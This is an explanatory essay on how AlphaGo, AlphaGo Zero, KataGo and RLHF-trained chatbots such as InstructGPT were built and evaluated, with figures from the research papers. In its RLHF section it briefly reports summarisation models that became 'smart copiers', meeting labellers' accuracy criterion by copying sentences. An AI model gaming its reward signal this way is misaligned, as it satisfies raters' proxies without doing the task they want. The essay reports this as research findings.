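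Silver and colleagues compare this 85% with the 11% that the best earlier network, trained only on human moves, had won against Pachi. AlphaGo's own imitating policy won 55% of its games against Pachi in DeepMind's tournament between programs, without any search and with Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move. Reinforcement learning therefore probably added 30 percentage points or fewer to the win rate against Pachi, and better imitation accounts for the rest of the rise from 11%. Dean wrongly attributes the 11% to AlphaGo's imitating policy, which would make reinforcement learning responsible for the entire rise.

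### Judging a position

The value network had the job that Müller thought so difficult. Given a position, it had to predict the result if the RL policy played both sides from there:

v(s) = E[z | s]

where z is the result, +1 or −1. Ideally it would have predicted the result under perfect play, but nobody has data on that.

DeepMind first trained the network on the human games, but it overfitted. Each game contains about 180 positions, all with the same result, and successive positions differ by only one stone, so the network could lower its error by memorising each game and its winner. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and result, was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones.

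The remedy was to generate more than 30 million games and use only one position from each. The imitating policy played the first moves, up to a randomly chosen point. The program then picked one move at random from all the legal ones, and the RL policy played both sides to the end. The training data included only the position right after the random move and the game's final result. The weaker opening play and the random move made the positions more varied, while the result still came from the RL policy's play. The errors were now 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so very little overfitting remained.

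With θ for the weights, each gradient step was

Δθ = α(z − v(s))∇v(s)

The target z is the final result of the game, whereas TD learning uses a later estimate as its target. Barto and colleagues call this *Monte Carlo policy evaluation*, estimating a policy's values from the results of complete episodes. The result of one game contains a lot of luck, but this matters less when the program can play another 30 million games. Earlier Go programs that used TD learning with neural networks reached only a weak amateur level on small boards.

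A single evaluation by the trained network was almost as accurate as playing out games from the position with the RL policy and averaging the results, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

### Searching with the networks

The strongest Go programs before AlphaGo already used *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), a form of look-ahead that simulates many continuations and spends most effort on the promising ones. The program builds a tree that starts from the current position and branches at every move. For each move in the tree it stores three numbers: the visit count N, the average evaluation Q and the *prior* P, which is the probability that the imitating policy gives to the move. One simulation goes as follows:

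1. Starting from the current position, the program picks the move with the highest score by the formula below, then does the same for the opponent's reply, and so on until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. If simulations have reached the position there often enough (40 times, by default), the program adds it to the tree. The imitating policy then supplies a prior for every legal move.
3. The program evaluates the position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, and the rollout policy plays one quick game to the end. The evaluation is the average of the two. If the value network gives 0.4 and the quick game is a loss, the result is (0.4 − 1)/2 = −0.3.
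4. The program goes back along the path, adds 1 to each N and includes the new evaluation in each Q.

The score that decides which move to follow is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where N(s, a) is the number of visits to move a, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Q favours moves that have done well so far. The second term is a bonus for exploration. It is large when the imitating policy likes the move and shrinks each time the program tries it.

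Suppose c = 1 and the program has made 100 visits in all, so √N(s) = 10. Move A has a Q of 0.50, a prior of 0.6 and 80 visits. Move B has a Q of 0.55, a prior of 0.1 and 5 visits.

A: 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81 ≈ 0.57

B: 0.55 + 0.1 × 10/6 ≈ 0.72

The program tries B next, even though a human would be six times as likely to play A. If that simulation goes badly and returns −0.5, B's average drops to (5 × 0.55 − 0.5)/6 = 0.375 and its score to about 0.52, so A is ahead again. AlphaGo used c = 5, which gives the bonus much more weight than this example does. As the number of visits grows, the bonuses shrink and the choice depends mainly on Q.

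When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average value, Q, would be riskier, because a few overly high evaluations can inflate Q for a move with few visits.

Silver and colleagues note that mixing the value network's estimates with the results of complete rollouts resembles TD(λ) in some respects, since TD(λ) also blends later estimates with final results. But the search does not train the networks, whose weights stay fixed during a match. The statistics in the search tree only help to choose moves in the current game. Unlike REINFORCE, the search also needs a way to work out exactly which position follows from each move. The rules of Go provide this, so the program can try out a move thousands of times without playing it.

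### How much did reinforcement learning contribute?

DeepMind found that AlphaGo played better with priors from the imitating policy than with priors from the RL policy, even though the RL policy was clearly stronger. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans choose among a varied set of promising moves, while RL optimises for the single best one.

This would matter because the selection formula gives each move a bonus proportional to its prior probability. Suppose the RL policy gives 0.97 to its top move and 0.001 to a better alternative, while the imitating policy gives that alternative 0.05. The alternative's bonus is then fifty times smaller with the RL policy, and the search may hardly explore it. A policy that plays without search loses little by putting nearly all its probability on one good move, but a search needs several candidates and can reject the bad ones itself.

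The RL policy's contribution was therefore to play the games from which the value network learned, and it chose none of AlphaGo's moves in a match. DeepMind also tried a value network based on the imitating policy's play, and AlphaGo did worse with it. Silver and colleagues gave no win rates for either comparison, so the size of these effects is unknown.

"Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" reports ratings for AlphaGo with different parts removed. Each version ran on a single machine with five seconds per move. In versions without the policy network trained to imitate human moves, a simpler pattern-based predictor supplied the initial move probabilities for the search.

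| Version | Imitating policy | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete AlphaGo | yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| No value network | yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
| No rollouts | yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
| No imitating policy | no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| Value network only | no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| Imitating policy only, no search | yes | no | no | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only | no | no | yes | 1,457 |

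The version without the value network used nothing that came from reinforcement learning. It still won 98% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, rated 1,929. So imitation and search were enough to produce the best Go program at the time.

Adding the value network raised AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, and the complete program won 95% of its games against the version without it. Removing the rollouts lowered the rating by 713 points, and removing the policy that imitated human moves lowered it by 813. By this measure, the value network, which depended on reinforcement learning, mattered least of the three. These differences can't be added up because the parts overlap. For example, adding the value network to a version that had only rollouts raised the rating by 620 points.

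The share of the 474-point gain credited to reinforcement learning (RL) depends partly on how RL is defined. Barto and colleagues describe the value network as a product of RL, and learning values from experience has always been part of the field, so on that view RL gets credit for all 474 points. The REINFORCE stage alone deserves less, because a value network based on the imitating policy would presumably have produced some of the gain.

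With the imitating policy in place, AlphaGo played better with only rollouts than with only the value network. The version with rollouts had an Elo rating of 2,416, against 2,177 for the other, and won 61% of the games between the two. Barto and colleagues write that the value network alone did better than rollouts alone, but this is true only of the versions without the imitating policy.

The 474 points from the value network may nevertheless have decided whether AlphaGo could beat a professional. Fan Hui, the European champion, had a rating of 2,908. Running the complete program on many machines, with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, raised its rating from 2,890 to 3,140. With the same 250-point gain, the version without the value network would have reached only about 2,670. On these figures, it would have been the best Go program up to that time but would still have lost to Fan Hui most of the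 time.

### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, from 5 to 9 October 2015 and won the formal match 5–0. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, which allowed much less time per move. He had chosen the time limits, and both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

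AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in this match than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had in its match against the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue used an evaluation function that people had written. AlphaGo could examine fewer positions because its networks selected better candidates and evaluated them more accurately.

AlphaGo became famous for its match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Each player had two hours per game plus overtime. AlphaGo won 4–1, losing only the fourth game (Google, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, 2016). Lee still thought that humans could challenge the program at its level at the time (Janjevic, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*, 2016).

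AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of the match astonished the commentators, and Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. According to Dean, that number came from the policy trained to imitate human players. A move with such a low prior gets almost no bonus in the selection formula, so the search must have settled on it because its evaluations were good. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, sees the move as a signal that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems. It is good evidence that AlphaGo could go beyond imitation, but reinforcement learning wasn't solely responsible, because AlphaGo needed the search to find the move.

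Google estimated that Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo responded with a mistake and lost the game. A plausible explanation is that the search uses the same priors for the opponent's moves, so it would have run few simulations of a move to which the imitating policy gave such a low probability.

The program that beat Lee was a later version of the one in the 2016 paper. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give it a rating of 3,739, against 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui, a gap that corresponds to winning about 97% of games. Its networks were larger and had trained for longer, and it ran on 48 of Google's specialised AI chips. Its value network also learned from fast games that the whole of AlphaGo, search included, played against itself. DeepMind repeated this process several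 times, using each improved value network to play stronger games for training the next. The published ratings don't separate the effect of this change from that of the larger networks. Still, self-play probably mattered more to the victory over Lee than the 2016 tournament suggests, even though the REINFORCE-trained policy alone no longer supplied the value network's training games.

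## How did AlphaGo Zero learn without human games?

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues presented in October 2017, learned entirely from games it played against itself, using search to choose its moves. Its neural network started with random weights and was never trained on human games. For each position, the network outputs a probability p for every move and a value v between −1 and 1, which predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. AlphaGo had used separate networks for these two outputs, along with hand-designed input features and quick rollouts. AlphaGo Zero's network takes as input only the stones on the board, now and at the previous seven steps, and whose turn it is.

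### Search as a teacher

AlphaGo's search mainly helped it to choose moves during a match. In AlphaGo Zero, the search also produces the answers that the network learns from. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations with almost the same selection formula as AlphaGo, but only the network evaluates new positions.
2. It turns the visit counts into probabilities π and chooses its move from them. Suppose the network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search visited them 400, 1,120 and 80 times. The search probabilities are then 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05.
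3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. For every position, the program stores π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. Gradient steps move p towards π and v towards z, and the better network guides the search in later games.

The search usually finds better moves than the network alone because it examines the moves that could follow. In the example, A may look natural, but the simulations find a reply that captures a large group, so A's average evaluation drops and most of the visits go to B. After training, the network gives B a higher probability than A from the start, so the next search can use its simulations to explore the moves after B.

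Silver and colleagues describe this as an approximate form of policy iteration, Howard's method of repeatedly evaluating and improving a policy. The search improves the policy, and games played using the search evaluate it. Howard's method never makes a policy worse, but AlphaGo Zero has no such guarantee, since its network only approximates the search and learns from a sample of games. DeepMind therefore tested the network after every 1,000 gradient steps. The new version played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it in self-play only if it won more than 55%.

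### The loss function

Each gradient step reduces a single number, the *loss*:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network gives a value of 0.2 and the player loses, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. If the player wins, it is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The target is the final result, as it was for AlphaGo's value network, so this is again Monte Carlo policy evaluation, not TD learning.

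The second term, the *cross-entropy*, measures how badly p matches the search probabilities π. In the example it is about 1.09, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if p equaled π. With a softmax output, the step changes each move's score in proportion to π(a) − p(a), which is −0.35 for A, +0.40 for B and −0.05 for C.

AlphaGo used this same rule to imitate human players, but in AlphaGo Zero the move to imitate comes from the search. Winning a game changes v, which changes what later searches recommend. It does not directly make the winner's moves more probable, because AlphaGo Zero does not use REINFORCE. Credit assignment is much easier this way because the search gives each position its own target.

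In the third term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights and c is 0.0001. This term keeps the weights small, which helps prevent overfitting.

### Exploration

A program that learns only from its own search can keep missing good moves. If the network gives a good move almost no probability, the search hardly visits it, and training then keeps its probability low. DeepMind added randomness to prevent this. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose moves at random in proportion to how often the search had visited them, so it played a move with 5% of the visits 5% of the time. After that, it always played the most visited move.

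The program also added noise to the priors for the position on the board:

P(a) = 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 η(a)

Here η is a random set of probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, that puts most of its weight on a small share of the moves. If a move has a p of 0.001 and gets an η of 0.2, its prior rises about fiftyfold, to about 0.05. The search then explores the move properly but can still reject it.

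### The two training runs

The first run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it played that version under the time limits of the Seoul match and won 100–0, using four of Google's AI chips while its opponent used 48.

Three hours into training, the program played like a human beginner and mostly tried to capture stones. By 19 hours, its play reflected which groups could survive and how stones exert influence at a distance. It discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored some that nobody had known. Surprisingly, it was slow to learn *ladders*, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board and are among the first things human players learn.

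The second run used a network with twice as many blocks of layers and took 40 days and 29 million games. DeepMind then rated the programs in a tournament with five seconds per move. AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, used the same learning algorithm but started from human games.

| Program | Started from human games | Search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
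| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | no | yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | yes | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | yes | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | no | no | 3,055 |

Without any search, AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong as the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui. Training had taught the network to pick many of the moves that search would have found. Adding search back still raised its rating by 2,130 Elo points.

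The 100–0 score can't be credited solely to learning without human games, because the network had improved too. DeepMind trained four network designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Switching to a *residual* network, which has shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers, raised the rating by over 600 points. Using one network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions added around 600 more. So a large part of the gap between the two programs probably came from the network's design.

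### Human games as a teacher

For a fairer comparison, DeepMind used human games from the KGS Go server to train a network of the same design as the one in the three-day run. This network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of training. Predicting human moves is a different skill from choosing good ones, and the two differ more once a program plays better than the people it could copy.

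It is less clear which network was better at predicting the winners of professional games. The paper says the human-trained network was, but its figures show a larger error for that network (0.207) than for the other (0.177).

This experiment compares self-play with pure imitation, so it doesn't show whether human games are a useful starting point for self-play. The closest test of that is AlphaGo Master, which learned from human games before self-play. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 in a match with two hours per player. However, Master also kept the old hand-designed features and rollouts, so the human games may not explain its loss.

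### What the program still had

AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but DeepMind gave it the exact rules of Go, which its search needs just as AlphaGo's did.

AlphaGo Zero also had an exact score. Under the rules people normally use, players have to settle the borders between their areas before anyone can count the points, and two programs that move at random never do. DeepMind therefore used the Tromp–Taylor rules, a version of the scoring written for computers, which determine a winner wherever play stops. Even the first, random games then produced a correct reward. The final score was enough for AlphaGo Zero to learn from, so unlike Samuel's checkers program, it needed no hints about what a good position looks like.

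AlphaGo Zero could play a practically unlimited number of simulated games. At 0.4 seconds a move and 200 moves a game, the 4.9 million games of the first run would have taken a single machine about 12 years, so DeepMind must have run many at once. No human could play more than a tiny fraction of that number. The games required only computing time, and a disastrous move did no harm.

Self-play also gave the program an opponent of equal strength, so it won about half its games at every stage of training. A beginner who plays only professionals loses every game, and a reward that is always −1 doesn't show which moves were better.

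DeepMind's engineers made some smaller contributions by building in the fact that Go looks the same after a rotation or reflection, taking the network design from image recognition, and tuning the search settings in preliminary runs. They left out a rule that all earlier Go programs had used, which banned filling in the small spaces that keep one's own groups alive, so AlphaGo Zero had to learn that this is usually suicidal.

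### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero (2018) applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, and reached superhuman strength in all three. It no longer used rotated and reflected positions, which would make no sense in chess because pawns move in only one direction. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that other researchers have since reproduced the algorithm and reached the same standard in more games, including Hex.

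Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero (2020) did not need the rules of the game for its search. It searched using a learned model of the game, a network that takes a summary of the current situation and a possible action and predicts the next summary and the reward. The summary only has to contain what is needed to predict rewards, values and good moves, so it does not have to describe the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and also learned to play Atari video games without being given their rules.

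But MuZero still learned from real games, in which the actual rules decided what happened and who won. It didn't need a perfect simulator for the search, as AlphaGo Zero did, but it still needed AlphaGo Zero's other two conditions, a correct reward and unlimited practice.

### How superhuman is superhuman?

The best public evidence about programs of this kind comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a three-game match (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin had a head start of two stones. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts this at about 17 points and adds that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours plus overtime. After losing the first game badly, Shin set out to protect his head start in the second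 and won by 4.5 points. KataGo is superhuman in the ordinary sense, since it has to give the best human a head start, but humans can still measure its advantage.

*Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested KataGo against a higher standard, perfect play, using endgame puzzles that another program can solve exactly. KataGo had difficulty competing with that program.

KataGo's losses to bad players are far more surprising. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It started with random weights and would have lost every game, so the researchers first had it play early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones.

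Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass while a few of the adversary's hopeless stones were still in KataGo's area. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Human players would agree to remove such stones, but under the Tromp–Taylor rules the stones stay and the area doesn't count. This was arguably a technicality, and it worked only when KataGo used little or no search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all of its 1,000 games.

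The next adversary won without relying on a technicality, by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding and capturing it. It won 97.3% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is well above the level of the best humans. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. It typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

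Yet this adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and then used the same trick without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS, and even won after giving it a head start of nine stones. With that advantage, a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other programs have such weaknesses too. A separate group trained an adversary that won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move.

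An Elo rating can't reveal a weakness like this, because it comes from games against opponents that play to win in the usual way. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 also came from such games. It shows that the program was far stronger than the others in the tournament, but doesn't rule out mistakes that a beginner would avoid.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with ring-shaped groups as the starting point for some of its self-play games, 0.08% at first. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the updated KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

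Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training. A new adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. The researchers also trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, each learning to beat the other's latest version. The final KataGo handled all the earlier attacks well. But a fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move. More search did help in this case, reducing the same adversary's win rate to 4% at 4,096 simulations.

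A third suspected cause was the network design. KataGo's convolutional network worked from small local patterns, and a ring can be too large to recognise that way. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a *transformer*, a design that can relate distant points of the board directly. It still lost 78% of its games against an adversary that used rings. They think self-play is a likely cause, since a program that only plays itself is unlikely to explore strange positions that neither side would normally allow.

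That can't be the whole explanation. Ju and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a million human games, without self-play, and in their test the ring attack had a 70% chance of success against it. A network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers cut this to 24%. However, the test used positions from 24 existing games, not a new adversary trained to exploit the new network. KataGo's own repairs had also worked against known attacks, so the improvement may not hold against new ones. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so networks don't learn to judge them properly from either.

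KataGo itself switched designs in 2026 and released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports much stronger play and "fewer misreads in complicated fights". Given what happened to the earlier transformer, finding out whether the rings still work against the new networks would require training a new adversary.

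## How are human preferences turned into a reward for a chatbot?

No rule can score a chatbot's answer the way the rules of Go decide who won a game. A program can count the lines in a poem about autumn, but nobody knows a formula for whether the poem is good. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer". He explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that developers can't write a precise loss function for what people want from a chatbot, so they use people's preferences as a stand-in.

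RL can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, so having a person score everything the program does during training would be far too expensive. Instead, people judge a sample of the program's behaviour, and developers train a network, the *reward model*, to predict their judgements. The reward model then scores everything else.

### Backflips and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made this work with modern neural networks. Earlier researchers had also trained programs on human ratings and rankings, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano later recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations.

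The agent starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. Each choice takes about three to five seconds. A network learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to every moment of a clip, and the agent uses RL to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can. The person keeps judging new clips as the agent improves. The RL part uses existing methods, such as an actor–critic algorithm for the Atari games.

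They first tried tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, including a version of pole balancing, an agent trained on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched one trained on the real reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in Enduro, a racing game, it beat the same algorithm trained on the real score, because people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car.

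The backflip was a harder test because no reward for it existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The robot got about 70 hours of simulated practice in that time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which worked but produced a backflip that was "a lot less elegant".

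Each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so the robot learned its backflip from at most 900 bits. Turing was right that rewards carry little information, but a reward model can reuse that information at every moment of practice. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare two clips consistently than to score each one.

### From robots to summaries

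*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. GPT-2 could already write fluent text, so unlike the robot, it did not start from random behaviour. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a passage. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained model's text to the original's in 88% of comparisons when the aim was a positive tone, and in 86% when it was vivid description.

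Summaries went less well. After training on 60,000 human choices, the models became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which skipped the irrelevant opening of a text and then copied whole sentences. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. The labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people. But the researchers and labellers agreed on the best of four summaries only 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 25%.

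Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues therefore put much more work into the labelling for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Labellers now chose between two summaries and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

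The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site. They measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) trained on the comparisons won 61% of the time, while a model about ten times larger that had only imitated the authors' summaries won 43%. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which labellers tended to prefer. Among the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the gap.

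Training a model to imitate human-written summaries has two weaknesses. It treats an invented fact and a harmless synonym alike, because both depart from the human text, and it teaches the model to copy bad summaries just as it copies good ones. A reward model can learn both distinctions if the labellers can make them.

### The stages of InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost anything a user might ask. They started from GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, and called the result InstructGPT. Most of their *prompts*, the requests the model answers, came from OpenAI's customers. Nearly half asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement. The training has four stages:

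1. **Pretraining.** This makes GPT-3 good at continuing text, which is not the same as answering. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, whereas InstructGPT wrote a story.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Labellers write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them token by token. There were 12,725 training prompts, mostly written by labellers.
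3. **Reward model.** The model produces several answers to each of 33,207 prompts, and labellers rank them from best to worst. A separate network learns to predict the rankings.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answers prompts from a set of 31,144 that come without any human answers or rankings, and the reward model scores each answer. PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, makes high-scoring answers more probable, while a KL penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version.

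Only the last stage is RL. In the other three, a network learns from right answers in the data, though in the third these are just the labellers' opinions. The later stages also need far less computation than pretraining. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took about 0.13% as much as pretraining, and RL about 1.6%.

As in Go, predicting what people would do was a different skill from doing well. When training continued past one pass through the example answers, the fine-tuned model got worse at predicting answers it had not seen, but people rated its own answers higher. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes.

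### How the reward model works

The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer outputs one number, the score for a whole answer to a given prompt, instead of a probability for every possible next token. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI used it to train models of every size. A version with 175 billion was less stable in training and would have needed much more compute to run.

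Nobody gives the network the correct scores, because labellers only say which answer is better. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A preferred) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾)

This is the softmax again, applied to two answers in place of two actions. The loss for a pair is

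loss = −ln P(the answer the labeller preferred)

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the reward model predicts that a labeller will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If the labeller does prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the labeller prefers B, it is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31. Each gradient step pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.27 if the labeller chose A and 0.73 if they chose B, so surprising choices change the model more.

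Labellers often disagree, and the formula turns disagreement into a smaller difference in score. If 73 out of 100 labellers would choose A, a difference of 1 gives an average loss of about 0.58. A difference of 3 would give about 0.86, because the loss would be 3.05 for each of the other 27. The difference between two scores therefore measures how many people would choose one answer over the other, not how much better that answer is. A small improvement that everybody notices can produce a larger difference in score than a large improvement that most people miss.

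Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings. A difference of 1 between scores equals about 174 Elo points. As with Elo, only differences matter, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the predicted preference. OpenAI therefore shifted all of InstructGPT's scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged 0.

InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time because this was faster than judging separate pairs. Four answers give six pairs, and nine give 36. The loss for a prompt is the average over its pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once.

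### Whose preferences?

About 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, wrote the examples and ranked the answers. OpenAI selected them with a screening test that checked, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers'. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

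These labellers agreed with each other on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. A separate group, which had not taken the screening test or produced any training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison, so the reward model learned from many choices that another labeller would have reversed.

Ouyang and colleagues measured how well reward models predict the choices of new people by splitting the labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by labellers in the held-out group. Labellers agree with each other at about the same rate. A perfect predictor could do somewhat better, because a labeller agrees with the majority more often than with another individual labeller.

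So the reward model generalises to similar labellers, but this is weak evidence that it would do so for the general public. The researchers also influenced the results, since they wrote the instructions and settled unclear cases. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligns the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than with human values in general.

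### What did reinforcement learning add?

In the main evaluation, labellers compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen introduction with examples of good answers. They preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

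These are the best-known results, but they don't measure the effect of RL alone, because InstructGPT had also been through supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model without RL already did better than GPT-3 with the introduction. InstructGPT beat the fine-tuned model 73.4% of the time, so both stages made a clear difference.

Other measures divide the credit very differently. The first two rows of the table come from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a 2022 post that combines the results for all model sizes. The last two rows come from Ouyang and colleagues, cover only the largest models, and use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack.

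| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer suits a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Answer adds made-up information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA: answer is true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA: answer is true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced about three quarters of the improvement in suitability. It also made the model less likely to make things up in tasks such as summaries, where the answer should only use information from the prompt. RL then more than doubled the rate of made-up information, although it stayed well below GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, nearly all the improvement in answers that were both true and informative came with RL. Before RL, almost half of the fine-tuned model's true answers contained nothing useful to the user.

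A likely reason for both results is that the fine-tuned model had learned to be brief. Labellers' example answers to their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens, and a short answer has less room for both invented facts and information. The labelling instructions may also have contributed, because labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness during training. OpenAI reversed this order only for the final evaluation.

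Even the 73.4% reflects the combined effect of RL and extra human judgements, not the RL algorithm alone. InstructGPT also benefited from rankings of answers to 33,207 prompts, whereas the fine-tuned model used them only indirectly, when the researchers picked its best version by reward-model score. In a fairer test, labellers would have spent as much time writing extra example answers for the fine-tuned model as they spent ranking answers for InstructGPT.

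### Are a thousand good examples enough?

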